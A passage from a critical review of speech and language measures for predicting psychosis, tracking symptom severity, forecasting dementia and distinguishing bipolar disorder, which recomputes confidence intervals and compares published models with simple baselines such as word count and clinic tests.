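The perfect score is hard to reconcile with the method. Bedi and colleagues describe leaving out one participant at a time, redrawing the hull and checking whether that person fell inside it. But a three-dimensional hull has at least four corners, each of them a participant who did not develop psychosis. Leaving out that participant shrinks the hull, so the participant falls outside it. At least four of the 29 participants who did not develop psychosis should therefore have been false alarms, unless two people had identical scores. If the researchers instead drew the hull around all 29, false alarms were impossible.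 The informative finding is that all five people who developed psychosis fell outside the hull.

Five cases leave a great deal of uncertainty. If the method's true sensitivity is $s$, the chance that it identifies all five is $s^5$. A method that misses half of all future cases would still identify all five about once in 32 attempts. The 95 percent confidence interval starts at the sensitivity for which this chance is 2.5 percent:

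$$s^5 = 0.025 \quad\Rightarrow\quad s = 0.025^{1/5} \approx 0.48$$

The results are therefore compatible with any sensitivity from 0.48 to 1. This calculation assumes that the researchers fixed the features in advance, but they tried several statistics of coherence, including the average and the median, and used the minimum because it worked best on these participants. They warned that accuracy might be lower in a larger, separate sample.

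Three years later, *Prediction of psychosis across protocols and risk cohorts using automated language analysis* (Corcoran, Carrillo and colleagues, 2018) reported on 59 high-risk people in Los Angeles, 19 of whom developed psychosis within two years. Participants retold a story, answered questions about it and made up one of their own. Their answers averaged fewer than 20 words, too short to compare sentences, so the researchers measured the similarity of words spoken five to eight words apart. Accuracy was 83 percent, compared with 68 percent for predicting that nobody would develop psychosis. The 83 percent is probably too high, because the researchers chose 11 of the 14 features for differing significantly between the two outcome groups in the same 59 people.

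They then applied the classifier to the New York interviews. It identified three of the five people who developed psychosis and wrongly flagged five of the other 29. This test is more demanding than most in the field, but it is not fully independent, because the other three features came from the New York study. The researchers also rescaled and rotated the New York data as a whole to align it with the Los Angeles data, which a clinic could not do for a single new patient.

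Rezaii, Walker and Wolff (2019), in *A machine learning approach to predicting psychosis*, combined two other measures in a model. The first, semantic density, estimates how many separate ideas a sentence contains per noun, verb, adjective or adverb. The second is how close in meaning any of a person's sentences came to a group of words about voices and sounds. They trained the model on 30 people, seven of whom developed psychosis, and tested it on ten others. It was right about nine of the ten, hence the often-quoted accuracy of 90 percent.

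Each of the three tests in this table includes just five people who developed psychosis. The last column gives the accuracy of predicting that nobody would.

| Test | Future cases identified | 95% interval for sensitivity | False alarms | Accuracy | Always "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedi and colleagues, New York | 5 of 5 | 0.48–1.00 | 0 of 29 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Corcoran and colleagues, same New York group | 3 of 5 | 0.15–0.95 | 5 of 29 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
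| Rezaii and colleagues, held-out group | 4 of 5 | 0.28–0.99 | 0 of 5 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

The intervals overlap so much that the results give no reason to prefer one method. The 90 percent figure also comes from a group in which half the people developed psychosis, a much higher share than in a real clinic. Because only five people stayed free of psychosis, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 52 percent.

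Rezaii and colleagues took their speech samples from the clinical interview used to assess psychosis risk, which asks about hallucinations. The model may therefore have relied partly on symptoms that people reported, which a language model can also score directly. The researchers found that interviewers' questions did not significantly predict who became psychotic, and that people who became psychotic and those who did not had almost the same clinical ratings for unusual perceptions. These checks are reassuring, but with only seven people who became psychotic, they could easily miss a real difference.

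The three studies also differ on which features predict psychosis. Phrase length helped predict it in New York, but sentence length did not in Los Angeles. Rezaii and colleagues found no significant effect for words such as "which". The different speech tasks may explain some of these differences. The features found in each small study may also have separated its participants by chance.

Zhang, Carrió and colleagues found only these three studies that specifically examined prediction, and summarize their accuracies as "79% to 100%". Predicting that nobody in the New York group would develop psychosis would have been more than 79% accurate.

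Results from other cohorts are less encouraging. Morgan and colleagues studied 25 high-risk people, eight of whom developed psychosis over an average of seven years. Only two of the 12 language measures, both of graph connectivity, differed between these eight and the other 17, and only after adjustment for IQ. Coherence did not differ between the two groups.

*Predicting Ultra-High Risk Outcomes Using Linguistic and Acoustic Measures* (Tan, Lieu and colleagues, 2025) used a much shorter task in Singapore. Participants had 45 seconds to present themselves for an imaginary "most interesting person in Singapore" competition. The researchers analysed recordings from 41 people, of whom 12 developed psychosis, 14 remained at high risk and 15 recovered from the high-risk state. No model predicted psychosis significantly better than chance, and the best had a balanced accuracy of 0.595 (confidence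 interval 0.28 to 0.76).

The models predicted recovery better. Balanced accuracy was 0.74 for a model using words and pauses and 0.85 for one that added pitch and loudness. But the lower ends of their intervals, 0.52 and 0.51, were barely above chance, and none of the other eight models had an interval entirely above chance. The people who developed psychosis spoke fewer words and hesitated more than those who recovered, but not significantly more than those who remained at high risk. Tan and colleagues suggest that speech may reflect a person's capacity to improve more than it reflects their eventual diagnosis. Alternatively, 45 seconds may be too short to measure coherence.

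The five studies together include 56 people who developed psychosis. A single test would need about 60 such people to estimate a sensitivity of 0.80 to within 10 percentage points. In the cohort that the Singapore recordings came from, 17 of 173 high-risk people developed psychosis within two years, so a study there would need to follow about 600 high-risk people for that long.

The Accelerating Medicines Partnership Schizophrenia programme (AMP SCZ) is collecting speech from people at high risk of psychosis at several sites under a common protocol. *Collecting language, speech acoustics, and facial expression to predict psychosis* (Fusar-Poli, 2025) reports that high-risk people used fewer nouns, adjectives and adverbs than people from the community, and more referential language. They also used more complex grammar in two of the three speech tasks, which is hard to reconcile with the idea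 that simple grammar is an early sign. These comparisons do not show which high-risk people went on to develop psychosis.

### The amount a person says

Researchers can check whether an elaborate measure does better than counting words before crediting it with detecting psychosis. Stein and colleagues did this for 51 measures, chosen from more than 125 in the literature. They tested 59 German-speaking and 31 Russian-speaking patients, along with healthy speakers of each language. The German speakers talked about times when they had felt sad, afraid, angry or happy. The Russian speakers' tasks included telling the story in a comic strip and explaining how to assemble an IKEA chair.

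The researchers compared each measure with three simple ones: the number of words, the number of sentences and average sentence length. They correlated every measure with patients' total scores on the PANSS, a scale on which a clinician rates 30 symptoms from 1 to 7.

In Russian, no measure correlated more strongly with symptoms than the number of words, at −0.35. In German, average sentence length correlated at −0.28, and a handful of measures had slightly stronger correlations, including some of coherence and graph size. The graph measures averaged −0.31. Adding any one measure to a model that already included the best simple measure, age, sex and education explained at most another 10 percent of the variation in symptoms. Stein and colleagues warn that samples of this size may exaggerate even this small gain.

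Some elaborate measures may succeed because they depend on the amount of speech. A longer text usually has more different words, so its graph has more points. The lowest coherence score in an interview also tends to fall as the number of phrase pairs grows, even if the speaker is no less coherent. This could have affected the New York forecast. According to Corcoran and colleagues, people in that group who developed psychosis gave uninterrupted answers averaging 182 words, compared with 130 for the others. Comparing the forecast with one based only on word count would help show whether the amount of speech contributed to its accuracy.

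Word count is a good baseline, but it does little to explain psychosis, since people with depression also say less. Negative symptoms, which include saying little, predominated in both samples, so more talkative patients might give a different result. *Linguistic findings in persons with schizophrenia* links using more words to positive symptoms, which are additions to normal experience such as hallucinations and delusions. Tang and colleagues cite a study of 18 patients in which those with more disorganised thinking spoke more. Stein and colleagues tested each measure separately on short samples of speech, so a combination of measures, or an hour of conversation, could also do better than their results suggest.

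### Severity from sound alone

In *Predicting PANSS symptoms in schizophrenia spectrum disorders using speech only*, He, Kirdun and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate individual symptoms without a transcript. They pooled recordings of 453 patients from ten sites in Europe, Asia and the Americas and cut the recordings into 6,664 segments of up to a minute. For most symptoms, the best model used embeddings from a neural network trained on speech in many languages. No patient's segments appeared in both the training and test data.

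They emphasise that typical errors were about 1.5 points or less on the 7-point scale. How good that is depends on how much patients' scores vary, which $R^2$, the share of the variation that a model explains, takes into account. The table gives the typical error and $R^2$ for whole participants rather than segments, along with two comparisons calculated from the published figures.

| Symptom | Model's error | Error if everyone gets the average | Model's $R^2$ | $R^2$ if everyone gets their site's average |
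|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delusions | 1.53 | 1.68 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Disorganised thinking | 1.11 | 1.34 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| Hallucinations | 1.54 | 1.66 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| Blunted emotion | 1.03 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Social withdrawal | 1.43 | 1.58 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Lack of spontaneity in conversation | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Mannerisms and odd postures | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| Unusual thoughts | 1.28 | 1.62 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

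The model for mannerisms has one of the smallest errors but explains almost none of the variation in scores. Nearly all patients scored close to 1 on that symptom, so any guess near 1 would usually have a small error. The model for hallucinations reduces the typical error by only about an eighth of a point.

The last column tests for a possible shortcut. Average severity varied widely between sites; for delusions, it was 1.7 among the Czech patients and 4.3 among the French ones. Every site contributed people to both the training and the test data, so a model could do fairly well by recognising the language or the microphone and predicting that site's average. This rule would explain more of the variation than the model did for four of the eight symptoms, and about as much for unusual thoughts. The comparison is rough, because the rule's figures cover all the patients and the model's cover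 only about a tenth, and it doesn't prove that the models used the shortcut. Calculating $R^2$ within each site would show how much accuracy remains without the shortcut. The evidence is better for the other three symptoms, blunted emotion, disorganised thinking and lack of spontaneity, which a listener might hear in someone's voice.

The model's figures are also likely to be too favourable because He and colleagues chose the final model for each symptom by its error on the test set, which had about 45 people at most. They tried 16 algorithms with three sets of features, up to 48 candidates per symptom, and tuned them on separate validation data.

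### Monitoring for relapse

He and colleagues hope such models could warn of a relapse. They chose the eight symptoms because clinicians use them as markers of relapse. Recording speech is cheap, patients can do it at home, and working without transcripts makes it easier to cover many languages. The models underestimate severe symptoms, but the researchers argue that this matters less for relapse because a severe episode is usually obvious. Small changes in milder symptoms could give an earlier warning, and the models are most accurate in that range.

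Small changes are hard to detect because they may be only one point, while the typical error for several symptoms is about 1.5 points. As with depression, the error in an estimated change depends on whether the model's errors for the same person are similar each time. The error in the change would be about 2.1 points if the errors on the two occasions were unrelated, but about 0.9 if their correlation were 0.8.

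In a small, preliminary external test, He and colleagues applied the finished models to five new patients, who spoke Spanish or Catalan and were mostly older than the training group. They saw each patient twice, about three months apart. Typical errors were between 0.35 and 1.64 points for seven of the symptoms, but 3.19 for hallucinations. Clinicians had rated the patients' hallucinations from 3 to 5, while the model's estimates ranged from 0.9 to 1.5.

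The estimates of change were no better for delusions. The model's estimate rose for all five patients between the visits, while the clinicians' ratings stayed the same for four and fell for the fifth. The estimates may have risen because the second visit consisted mainly of picture descriptions, whereas the first included the full set of speech tasks. Five patients are far too few to judge the models, but a system that raised an alarm whenever the task changed would be of no use for monitoring patients.

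There is better evidence that speech changes along with symptoms. Tang and colleagues recorded 66 patients in 160 sessions, held soon after admission to hospital, at discharge, and three and six months later. They reduced 357 measures of speech to a single score, which was significantly related to thought disorder, negative symptoms and positive symptoms over time. Only 22 patients took part at three months and 18 at six. The analysis measured associations and did not test predictions on new patients. Some associations also differed between the acute and stable phases of illness, so a model fitted to patients in hospital might not work once they are home.

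He and colleagues call for studies that record patients repeatedly, before and during relapses. To be convincing, such a study would use the same speech task each time and set the alarm threshold in advance. It would count how many relapses the model flagged before anyone noticed them, and how many alarms were false. It would also compare the model with the rule that predicts no change, and with a count of the words the patient says.

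## Dementia and cognitive decline

Dementia is a decline in memory and thinking severe enough that people lose their independence. Alzheimer's disease causes 60 to 70 percent of cases (Hinojosa-Calleja, Calm and colleagues, 2026, *Survival analysis of spontaneous speech for predicting mild cognitive impairment-to-dementia conversion*). Unlike with depression or schizophrenia, researchers can check a speech model for Alzheimer's against the proteins in a person's brain as well as against a doctor's opinion.

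### What changes in speech

Healthy older people also struggle for words. *Speech and language in healthy ageing and Alzheimer's dementia* lists slower word processing and minor difficulties with articulation and grammar as normal changes of age. Alzheimer's disease also erodes memory for what words mean. The effects include longer pauses, vaguer words and more stock phrases, according to the neuroscientist Adolfo García, quoted in *Scientists Discover a Speech Trait That Can Foreshadow Cognitive Decline* (Cassella, 2026). In the mild stages, patients keep their articulation and most of their grammar, so they can sound fluent while conveying little.

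Idea density, the measure from the Nun Study, quantifies this emptiness by counting the ideas (actions, properties and relations) expressed per ten words. "The tall boy takes a cookie from the jar" expresses three ideas in nine words, or 3.3 per ten. "He is, you know, he is getting the thing there" expresses two ideas in ten words.

*Advancements in dementia research, diagnostics, and care in Latin America* reports that 36 to 90 percent of people with early Alzheimer's disease have speech or language deficits. If the lower figure is right, a test that relies on these deficits will miss most early cases.

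Picture description reveals trouble finding words because the researcher knows what the speaker is trying to say. In conversation, people can avoid a word they can't find, but a full description of the Cookie Theft picture has to mention the stool, the jar and the overflowing sink. The researcher can count how many of these a speaker names and how often the speaker says "thing" or "it" instead.

Verbal fluency tasks are harder. The speaker has one minute to name as many animals, or as many words beginning with a given letter, as possible. Both versions test speed and planning, but naming animals depends more on knowledge of meaning, according to *Longitudinal decline in semantic versus letter fluency, but not their ratio*. Most people name words in clusters, such as pets and then farm animals, and switch when they can't think of any more. Software can measure the clusters, the switches and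 the pauses between words, as well as the total number of words.

Psychologists used fluency tasks long before computers could score them, so a "speech biomarker" built on one is a cognitive test that people answer aloud. Ordinary speech gives a model less information about cognition. Cassella describes a 2026 study of more than 1,000 older adults in which features of spontaneous speech, especially the range and precision of vocabulary, were related to cognition. These features explained scores for language and planning better than scores for memory, which is usually the first ability to decline in Alzheimer's disease.

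### The ADReSS challenges

Before 2020, research groups chose their own subsets of the Pitt corpus, so nobody could compare their results, and the patients were older than the controls. Saturnino Luz and colleagues addressed both problems with a competition called ADReSS. They selected 78 people with dementia and 78 without, matched for age and sex. They also reduced steady background noise in the recordings and evened out the volume. They did not match the groups for schooling, which affects how people describe a picture.

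The test set contained 48 people, half of them with dementia. The organisers' model classified about 75 percent of them correctly from transcripts. Jiahong Yuan's team reached 89.6 percent, or 43 of the 48, by fine-tuning a language model on transcripts in which they had marked the pauses. With so few people, the 95 percent confidence interval for that accuracy runs from about 77 to 97 percent.

A second competition in 2021, ADReSSo, supplied only audio and added the task of predicting whose cognition would decline. Researchers have since used the datasets from both competitions mainly as benchmarks for new models. They have also used the cleaned recordings to check older results, and the recordings helped Liu and colleagues show that models could diagnose dementia from the silences in the original corpus.

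But these participants already had dementia, which families often notice without a test. A speech test would be more useful if it could detect milder impairment, predict who will get worse, or find the disease before symptoms appear.

### Mild impairment against healthy ageing

People with mild cognitive impairment do worse on cognitive tests than others of their age and schooling, but still manage everyday life. People with subjective cognitive decline feel that their memory is failing but score normally.

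In *Speech‐based digital cognitive assessment for clinical trials*, König, Tröger and colleagues (2026) gave an automated test to 736 people in five European cohorts, two of which they combined. A computer voice asked participants to learn a list of words and to name animals for a minute. The software turned 70 features of their answers, such as pauses, clusters and the rate of learning, into a single score, with higher scores meaning better cognition. Four of the researchers, including König and Tröger, work for ki:elements, which makes the test, and the full method is proprietary.

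| Cohort | Stage | People | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | Subjective decline | 85 | 0.58 |
| Scotland | Healthy | 77 | 0.53 |
| Germany | Healthy or subjective decline | 111 | 0.71 |
| Germany | Mild impairment | 48 | 0.46 |
| Sweden | Subjective decline | 132 | 0.51 |
| Sweden | Mild impairment | 169 | 0.33 |
| Sweden | Dementia | 114 | 0.17 |

The study's text gives the average for Scotland as 0.71, but its table gives 0.53. The table's figure is more likely to be right, because about a third of the Scots without amyloid scored below 0.46.

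Scores fall with each stage of cognitive decline in both Sweden and Germany, but the average score for a given stage differs between the two countries. Germans with mild impairment scored almost as high as Swedes with none, so a clinic would need to set its own cutoff. The Swedes had less schooling and took the test in a clinic, while the Germans took it by phone, and the criteria for diagnosing impairment also differed between the cohorts.

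The AUC for separating impaired from unimpaired people was 0.82 in Sweden and 0.70 in Germany. The German figure is a better estimate of accuracy for mild impairment, because two fifths of the impaired Swedes had dementia, which is easier to detect. Even 0.70 may overstate how well the test detects impairment from speech, because one of the German studies diagnosed mild impairment partly from memory for a word list, and the automated test also scores this kind of memory. But clinicians often disagree about mild impairment, and errors in the diagnosis could lower the AUC.

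### Forecasting who will progress

Each year, 10 to 25 percent of people with mild cognitive impairment progress to Alzheimer's dementia, according to Hinojosa-Calleja and colleagues. The rest stay as they are, improve or develop another kind of dementia, so an accurate forecast would help doctors decide whom to follow closely.

Amini and colleagues (2024), in *Prediction of Alzheimer's disease progression within 6 years using speech*, used recordings from the Framingham Heart Study, which has followed residents of a Massachusetts town since 1948. Of 166 people with mild cognitive impairment, 90 developed Alzheimer's disease within six years. A model using speech, age, sex and schooling predicted who would develop the disease with 78.5 percent accuracy, which Cassella gives as nearly 80 percent, and 81 percent sensitivity. Predicting that everyone would develop it would have been 54 percent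 accurate.

The Framingham recordings are of neuropsychological examinations rather than casual speech, and they last 73 minutes on average in the sample described in *Detection of dementia on voice recordings using deep learning*. The transcripts include people's answers to memory tests, so a model's predictions from them partly depend on how well people did on those tests. The model's accuracy should be compared with that of the scores the examiner already recorded.

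Hinojosa-Calleja and colleagues made that kind of comparison at a memory clinic in Barcelona. They recorded 853 people with mild impairment doing three one-minute tasks: describing the Cookie Theft picture, naming animals and recalling a happy event from the past month. During follow-up, which averaged about a year and a half, 187 developed dementia. The researchers trained separate models on each task, on scores from the clinic's cognitive tests, and on age, sex, schooling and a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease. They tested the models on a fifth of the participants. The table shows the model with the best AUC for each kind of information. The last two columns give the estimated share of people still free of dementia after two years in the quarters with the lowest and highest predicted risk.

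| Information used | Two-year AUC | Dementia-free, lowest risk | Dementia-free, highest risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive tests | 0.82 | 98% | 49% |
| Naming animals | 0.74 | 92% | 58% |
| Picture description | 0.69 | 86% | 65% |
| Happy event | 0.67 | 94% | 61% |
| Age, sex, schooling and gene | 0.64 | 87% | 60% |

Only about 37 people in the test group developed dementia, so each AUC is uncertain by roughly 0.10 either way. Cross-validation on the other participants gave the same order for the top two, at 0.80 and 0.75. But in that cross-validation, a one-minute version of the field's standard task, picture description (0.66), and the happy event (0.59) both predicted dementia less accurately than age, sex, schooling and the gene (0.70).

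The animal-naming models each used between five and eight of 434 candidate features. All of them included the number of different animals named, which a nurse with a stopwatch could count. People in the highest-risk quarter named about eight or nine different animals, compared with 18 to 20 in the lowest-risk quarter.

Clinics also have the Mini-Mental State Examination (MMSE), a 30-point test of memory, attention and language that takes about ten minutes. At the start of the Barcelona study, people who later developed dementia averaged 24.62 points, with a standard deviation of 3.07. The others averaged 27.05, with a standard deviation of 2.47. If both sets of scores were roughly bell-shaped, the AUC of the MMSE alone would be

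$$\Phi\left(\frac{27.05-24.62}{\sqrt{2.47^2+3.07^2}}\right) \approx 0.73$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value. This is a rough estimate that ignores differences in how long the clinic followed people. Still, it suggests that a brief paper test would have forecast dementia about as well as the automated analysis of animal names.

The full cognitive tests had an advantage because the clinic used them to decide who was impaired. The study also came from a single centre and did not test whether animal naming adds anything to the cognitive scores. A smaller study, *Can Phonemic Verbal Fluency Be Used to Predict Alzheimer’s Disease?* (García-González, 2024), found no significant difference in fluency between patients who progressed and those who didn't. Only eight of its 25 patients progressed, so it could easily have missed a real difference.

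### Amyloid and tau before symptoms

Amyloid and tau accumulate in the brain years before dementia. König and colleagues compared their speech score with levels of both in the spinal fluid of people without dementia.

| Cohort | AUC for amyloid (95% interval) | AUC for tau (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Spain | 0.69 (0.54–0.83) | 0.82 (0.70–0.94) |
| Scotland | 0.56 (0.34–0.74) | 0.72 (0.56–0.88) |
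| Sweden | 0.74 (0.67–0.81) | 0.82 (0.77–0.88) |

The Spanish and Scottish cohorts come closest to being symptom-free. The Scottish result for amyloid is consistent with chance. The results for tau look better, but only seven Spanish and nine Scottish participants had abnormal tau.

The Swedish figures are more precise, but they mix people with subjective decline and people with mild impairment. Abnormal proteins were more common in the impaired group, so a score that reflected only which group a person was in would also predict them to some extent. Based on the published averages and counts, this alone would give an AUC of about 0.57 for amyloid and 0.62 for tau. The actual AUCs are well above this, so the score reflects more than the difference between the groups. The rest may just be differences in impairment within each group, or in age, which the comparison did not adjust for.

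In *Leveraging speech and artificial intelligence to screen for early Alzheimer's disease*, 200 participants listened to stories and retold them, and a model measured how far each retelling departed from the original. König and colleagues quote an AUC of 0.77 for detecting amyloid. More than half of the participants had mild impairment or mild Alzheimer's disease, so this result is also weak evidence of accuracy in people without symptoms.

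### Thirty-three patients and their brain scans

In *Benchmarking speech biomarkers of Alzheimer's against cognitive and neural measures*, Caro, Pérez and colleagues (2026) gave 33 patients with Alzheimer's disease and 33 healthy people fluency tasks, memory tests, planning tests and two kinds of brain scan. They trained a separate classifier on the data from each.

| Measure | AUC |
|---|---|
| Memory tests | 0.90 |
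| Brain volume (MRI) | 0.90 |
| Verbal fluency | 0.84 |
| Tests of planning and control | 0.79 |
| Brain connectivity (functional MRI) | 0.65 |

Fluency was significantly better than connectivity and did not differ significantly from the other measures. Caro and colleagues conclude that speech markers "appear non-inferior" to standard ones. The Global Brain Health Institute's summary, *Can a One-Minute Speech Test Rival Traditional Tools for Detecting Alzheimer's?*, goes further, saying that speech markers are not a second-rate fallback.

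The data don't support that much confidence. With 33 people in each group, an AUC of 0.84 is uncertain by about 0.10 either way, so fluency could be clearly worse than memory tests without the study detecting it. To show that one test is not inferior to another, researchers must set the largest acceptable gap in advance and then rule out a larger one. In the much bigger Barcelona study, which addressed a harder question, cognitive tests also did better than fluency. García, who co-wrote the benchmarking study, co-founded TELL, a company with a speech-testing app.

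The most informative features were the length and frequency of the words people produced. Both were related to right frontal brain volume after adjustment for social and demographic factors. This makes the classifier easier to trust than one that depends on unexplained acoustic properties.

### The speech clock

García also worked on a much larger study, *Speech clocks decode dementia phenotypes, social exposome, and biological aging* (Hernandez, Pedraza and colleagues, 2026). It covered 2,928 Spanish speakers in Argentina, Chile, Colombia, Mexico and Peru, according to Europa Press' *¿Puede tu voz indicar cómo envejeces y tu salud cognitiva?* (2026). Some were healthy, and others had mild impairment, Alzheimer's disease or frontotemporal dementia, which often affects behaviour or language first.

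The researchers trained a model to estimate a person's age from hundreds of features of speech, including pitch, pauses, vocabulary and emotional content. They then calculated

$$\text{speech age gap} = \text{estimated age} - \text{actual age}$$

A 70-year-old whose speech resembles that of a typical 76-year-old has a speech-based age gap of six years. Dolan (2026), in *Just a few minutes of speech may offer a window*, explains that researchers usually interpret a positive gap as accelerated ageing. The average gap was smallest in healthy people and larger in those with Alzheimer's disease and frontotemporal dementia. Larger gaps were also associated with worse cognition, older-looking brain scans and older biological ages estimated from DNA. Among people with Alzheimer's disease, they were associated with higher blood levels of p-tau217, a form of tau used as a marker of the disease.

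A difference between group averages can be certain but of little use for diagnosis. In an invented example, the gap averages 0 years in healthy people and 5 years in people with dementia, with a standard deviation of 10 years in each group. A study of thousands would easily detect that difference, but a random patient would have a larger gap than a random healthy person only 64 percent of the time. A rule that flagged everyone with a gap above 5 years would flag half of the patients and 31 percent of the healthy people. If one person in ten had dementia, only about 15 percent of those flagged would have it. The same calculation applies to the real averages and standard deviations.

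The gap was also larger in people who had faced more hardship, such as little schooling, food insecurity or poor access to health care. This was true of both healthy participants and patients. A screening test based on the gap could therefore raise more false alarms among poorer people.

Europa Press reports that the researchers do not consider the clock a diagnostic test, and that they measured most people only once. They therefore can't yet say whether someone whose gap widens is developing dementia. Live Science's *Your voice may reveal how fast you're aging* adds that the clock needs testing in other languages. Its vocabulary features may not transfer well, since *Automated Speech Markers of Alzheimer Dementia*, by Pérez-Toro, Ferrante and colleagues, found that measures of timing carried over between languages but those of word choice did not.

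### Speech, cognitive tests and blood

Blood tests are far better than speech at detecting Alzheimer's proteins. Palmqvist, Tideman and colleagues (2024) tested patients in the Swedish research programme that also provided König and colleagues' largest cohort (*Blood biomarkers to detect Alzheimer disease in primary care and secondary care*). A blood test combining p-tau217 with a measure of amyloid had an AUC of 0.97 in primary care. It was about 91 percent accurate, compared with 61 percent for primary care doctors using an examination, cognitive tests and a CT scan. The speech score's AUCs of 0.74 and 0.82 come from a sample that was somewhat harder to classify because it included no dementia patients, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

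Cognitive tests are closer to speech in accuracy. They forecast dementia better than speech did in Barcelona, and memory tests had a higher AUC than speech in the study by Caro and colleagues. For detecting amyloid in people with mild impairment, König and colleagues cite a study in which acoustic features had an AUC of 0.79 and standard cognitive tests 0.66. A blood test would detect amyloid better than either.

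A blood test can't show how well someone is functioning, though. To receive the new drugs that clear amyloid, patients need evidence of symptoms as well as amyloid, as Skirrow, Meepegama and colleagues (2025) explain in *Predicting Mild Cognitive Impairment in Amyloid Beta Biomarker Positive Individuals*. They studied 84 people with amyloid, of whom 46 were unimpaired. Skirrow and colleagues, four of whom work for the speech-testing company Novoic, propose automated speech tests to tell impaired people from unimpaired ones. The MMSE and similar tests serve the same purpose, but speech tests have practical advantages: no clinician has to give or score them, and people can take them at home.

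One use of the speech test is to reduce the number of spinal taps in drug trials. About 47 percent of the Swedish participants without dementia had abnormal amyloid, so researchers who wanted 100 people with abnormal amyloid would have to do spinal taps on about 212. If they first used the speech test at König and colleagues' cutoff, they would need only about 154 taps but would have to test the speech of 286 people. That could be worthwhile if the speech test costs very little. A blood test would avoid more spinal taps but requires a needle and a laboratory.

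Repeated testing could be a greater advantage. A person may do badly on one test because they slept poorly, and if such errors are unrelated from day to day, averaging four tests halves the typical error. But people also improve with practice, so the software has to change the word lists and categories, or that improvement may hide a decline.

The evidence is weaker for testing at home than for testing in a clinic. König and colleagues got their strongest results in Sweden, where patients used an app in a clinic with staff to help. The cohorts who took the test by phone had lower AUCs for impairment and amyloid, although they included fewer impaired people. The researchers planned follow-up tests over the next year to see whether the score tracks decline, but the 2026 results cover only the first test.

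## Telling one condition from another

A person who speaks slowly and says little may have depression, schizophrenia or dementia, or may just be tired. Diagnostic specificity is the degree to which a marker indicates one condition rather than illness in general. It is easily confused with the accuracy measure also called specificity, which depends on which people without the condition are tested. If they are all healthy volunteers, a model can have a specificity of 0.95 and still flag nearly every patient with another illness.

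Suppose a depression model flags 80 percent of people with depression, 20 percent of healthy people and 70 percent of people with some other psychiatric condition. In a study of depressed patients and healthy volunteers, its specificity is 0.80. A clinic then uses it on 100 new patients, of whom 30 have depression, 60 have another condition and 10 have none. The model flags 24, 42 and 2 of them, respectively. Its specificity in the clinic is 0.37, and 35 percent of the patients it flags have depression, only slightly more than the 30 percent among all the patients. The Korean study by Oh and colleagues, which compared depression with other psychiatric illnesses, had the same problem.

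A better design records people with several diagnoses under the same conditions. Few studies include as many groups as one described by the Brain & Behavior Research Foundation, in which 1,140 people all did the same five speech tasks online. They included 84 people with schizophrenia-spectrum disorders, 227 with bipolar disorder, 156 with major depression, 343 with mild psychotic experiences but no psychotic disorder, and 330 healthy people.

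### Psychosis and depression

To compare measures of psychosis, Stein and colleagues used a Russian sample that also included 18 people with mainly depressive symptoms, some of whom had bipolar disorder. These 18 people spoke about 96 words per task, almost the same as the 93 spoken by the 31 people with psychosis. The 30 healthy speakers spoke about twice as many words. The researchers calculated how strongly each of their 51 measures separated each patient group from the healthy group. The two sets of results correlated at 0.85, so a measure that distinguished psychosis from health usually distinguished depression from health too.

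The correlation exaggerates the overlap, because both comparisons used the same healthy speakers. If those 30 people happened to be unusually talkative, for example, both patient groups would look quiet. Even if neither illness affected speech at all, groups of these sizes would tend to produce a correlation of about

$$\frac{1/30}{\sqrt{(1/31+1/30)(1/18+1/30)}} \approx 0.44$$

Both patient groups also had two to three years less education than the healthy group, and the people with psychosis had mainly negative symptoms, which can resemble depression. Still, 0.85 is far above 0.44, and the near-identical word counts make it unlikely that the most successful measures are specific to psychosis.

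The exception was the use of particles, a class of small words that includes "not". People with psychosis used them more than healthy speakers did, and people with depression used them slightly less. Particle use was also one of the few measures in the German sample that tracked the severity of psychosis better than sentence length did. The result is promising, but particle use was the best of 51 measures in a small sample, and the German study had no depressed group, so it could not check whether particle use separates the two conditions.

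Part of the overlap arises because the illnesses share symptoms. *Linking spontaneous speech, cognition, and psychopathology across affective and psychotic disorders* reports that formal thought disorder occurs in up to 53 percent of people with major depression, up to 81 percent of people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder, and 6 percent of healthy people. Even a perfect detector of thought disorder would therefore be a poor test for schizophrenia.

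### Bipolar disorder

Bipolar disorder involves periods of mania, with high energy and fast, hard-to-interrupt speech, and usually periods of depression. Doctors find it hard to distinguish from unipolar depression, which is depression without mania. *Machine Learning Classification of Bipolar Disorder Across Mood States* (Yamaguchi, Kano and colleagues, 2026) cites figures that doctors initially diagnose 77 percent of bipolar patients with unipolar depression and take about six years on average to correct the mistake. In the meantime, a patient may take antidepressants alone, which can trigger mania.

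The most important comparison is therefore with unipolar depression, where accuracy falls sharply. Faurholt-Jepsen, Rohani and colleagues (2021), in *Voice analyses using smartphone-based data in patients with bipolar disorder*, analysed the everyday phone calls of 121 bipolar patients and 38 healthy people. The AUC for separating the two groups was 0.79, according to Zaher, Ahrens and colleagues' (2026) review of 43 studies, *Speech and Language Markers of Bipolar Disorder*. A year later the team compared bipolar patients, apparently the same 121, with people who had unipolar depression, and the AUC was 0.58.

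Yamaguchi and colleagues have the best recent result for distinguishing bipolar patients from healthy people. They recorded interviews of 30 to 60 minutes with 61 bipolar patients and 99 healthy volunteers in Japan, and their model had an AUC of 0.916. A model using only the sound of the voice did as well as the full model, while one using only the words had an AUC of 0.651. The researchers left out patients who also had an anxiety disorder, schizophrenia or dementia, although the wider project was recruiting people with those conditions and with major depression. Comparing bipolar patients with those participants would be much more informative than comparing them with healthy volunteers.

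The model distinguished patients in remission from healthy people (AUC 0.874) better than it distinguished depressed patients from healthy people (0.805). If it were detecting symptoms, it should have done worst on patients in remission. The model was also bad at telling manic or mixed states from depression (0.569). It seems to detect something that stays the same whatever the patient's mood, which could be a lasting feature of the illness or an effect of treatment.

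Lai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Speech analysis for differentiating bipolar disorder and major depressive disorder*, made the harder comparison, between the two disorders, in patients who were well at the time. They asked 41 people with bipolar disorder and 150 with major depression to talk for one minute about their recent mood and life. Their best model had an AUC of 0.807. This is surprisingly good, given that the phone-call study's AUC was only 0.43 for patients in remission.

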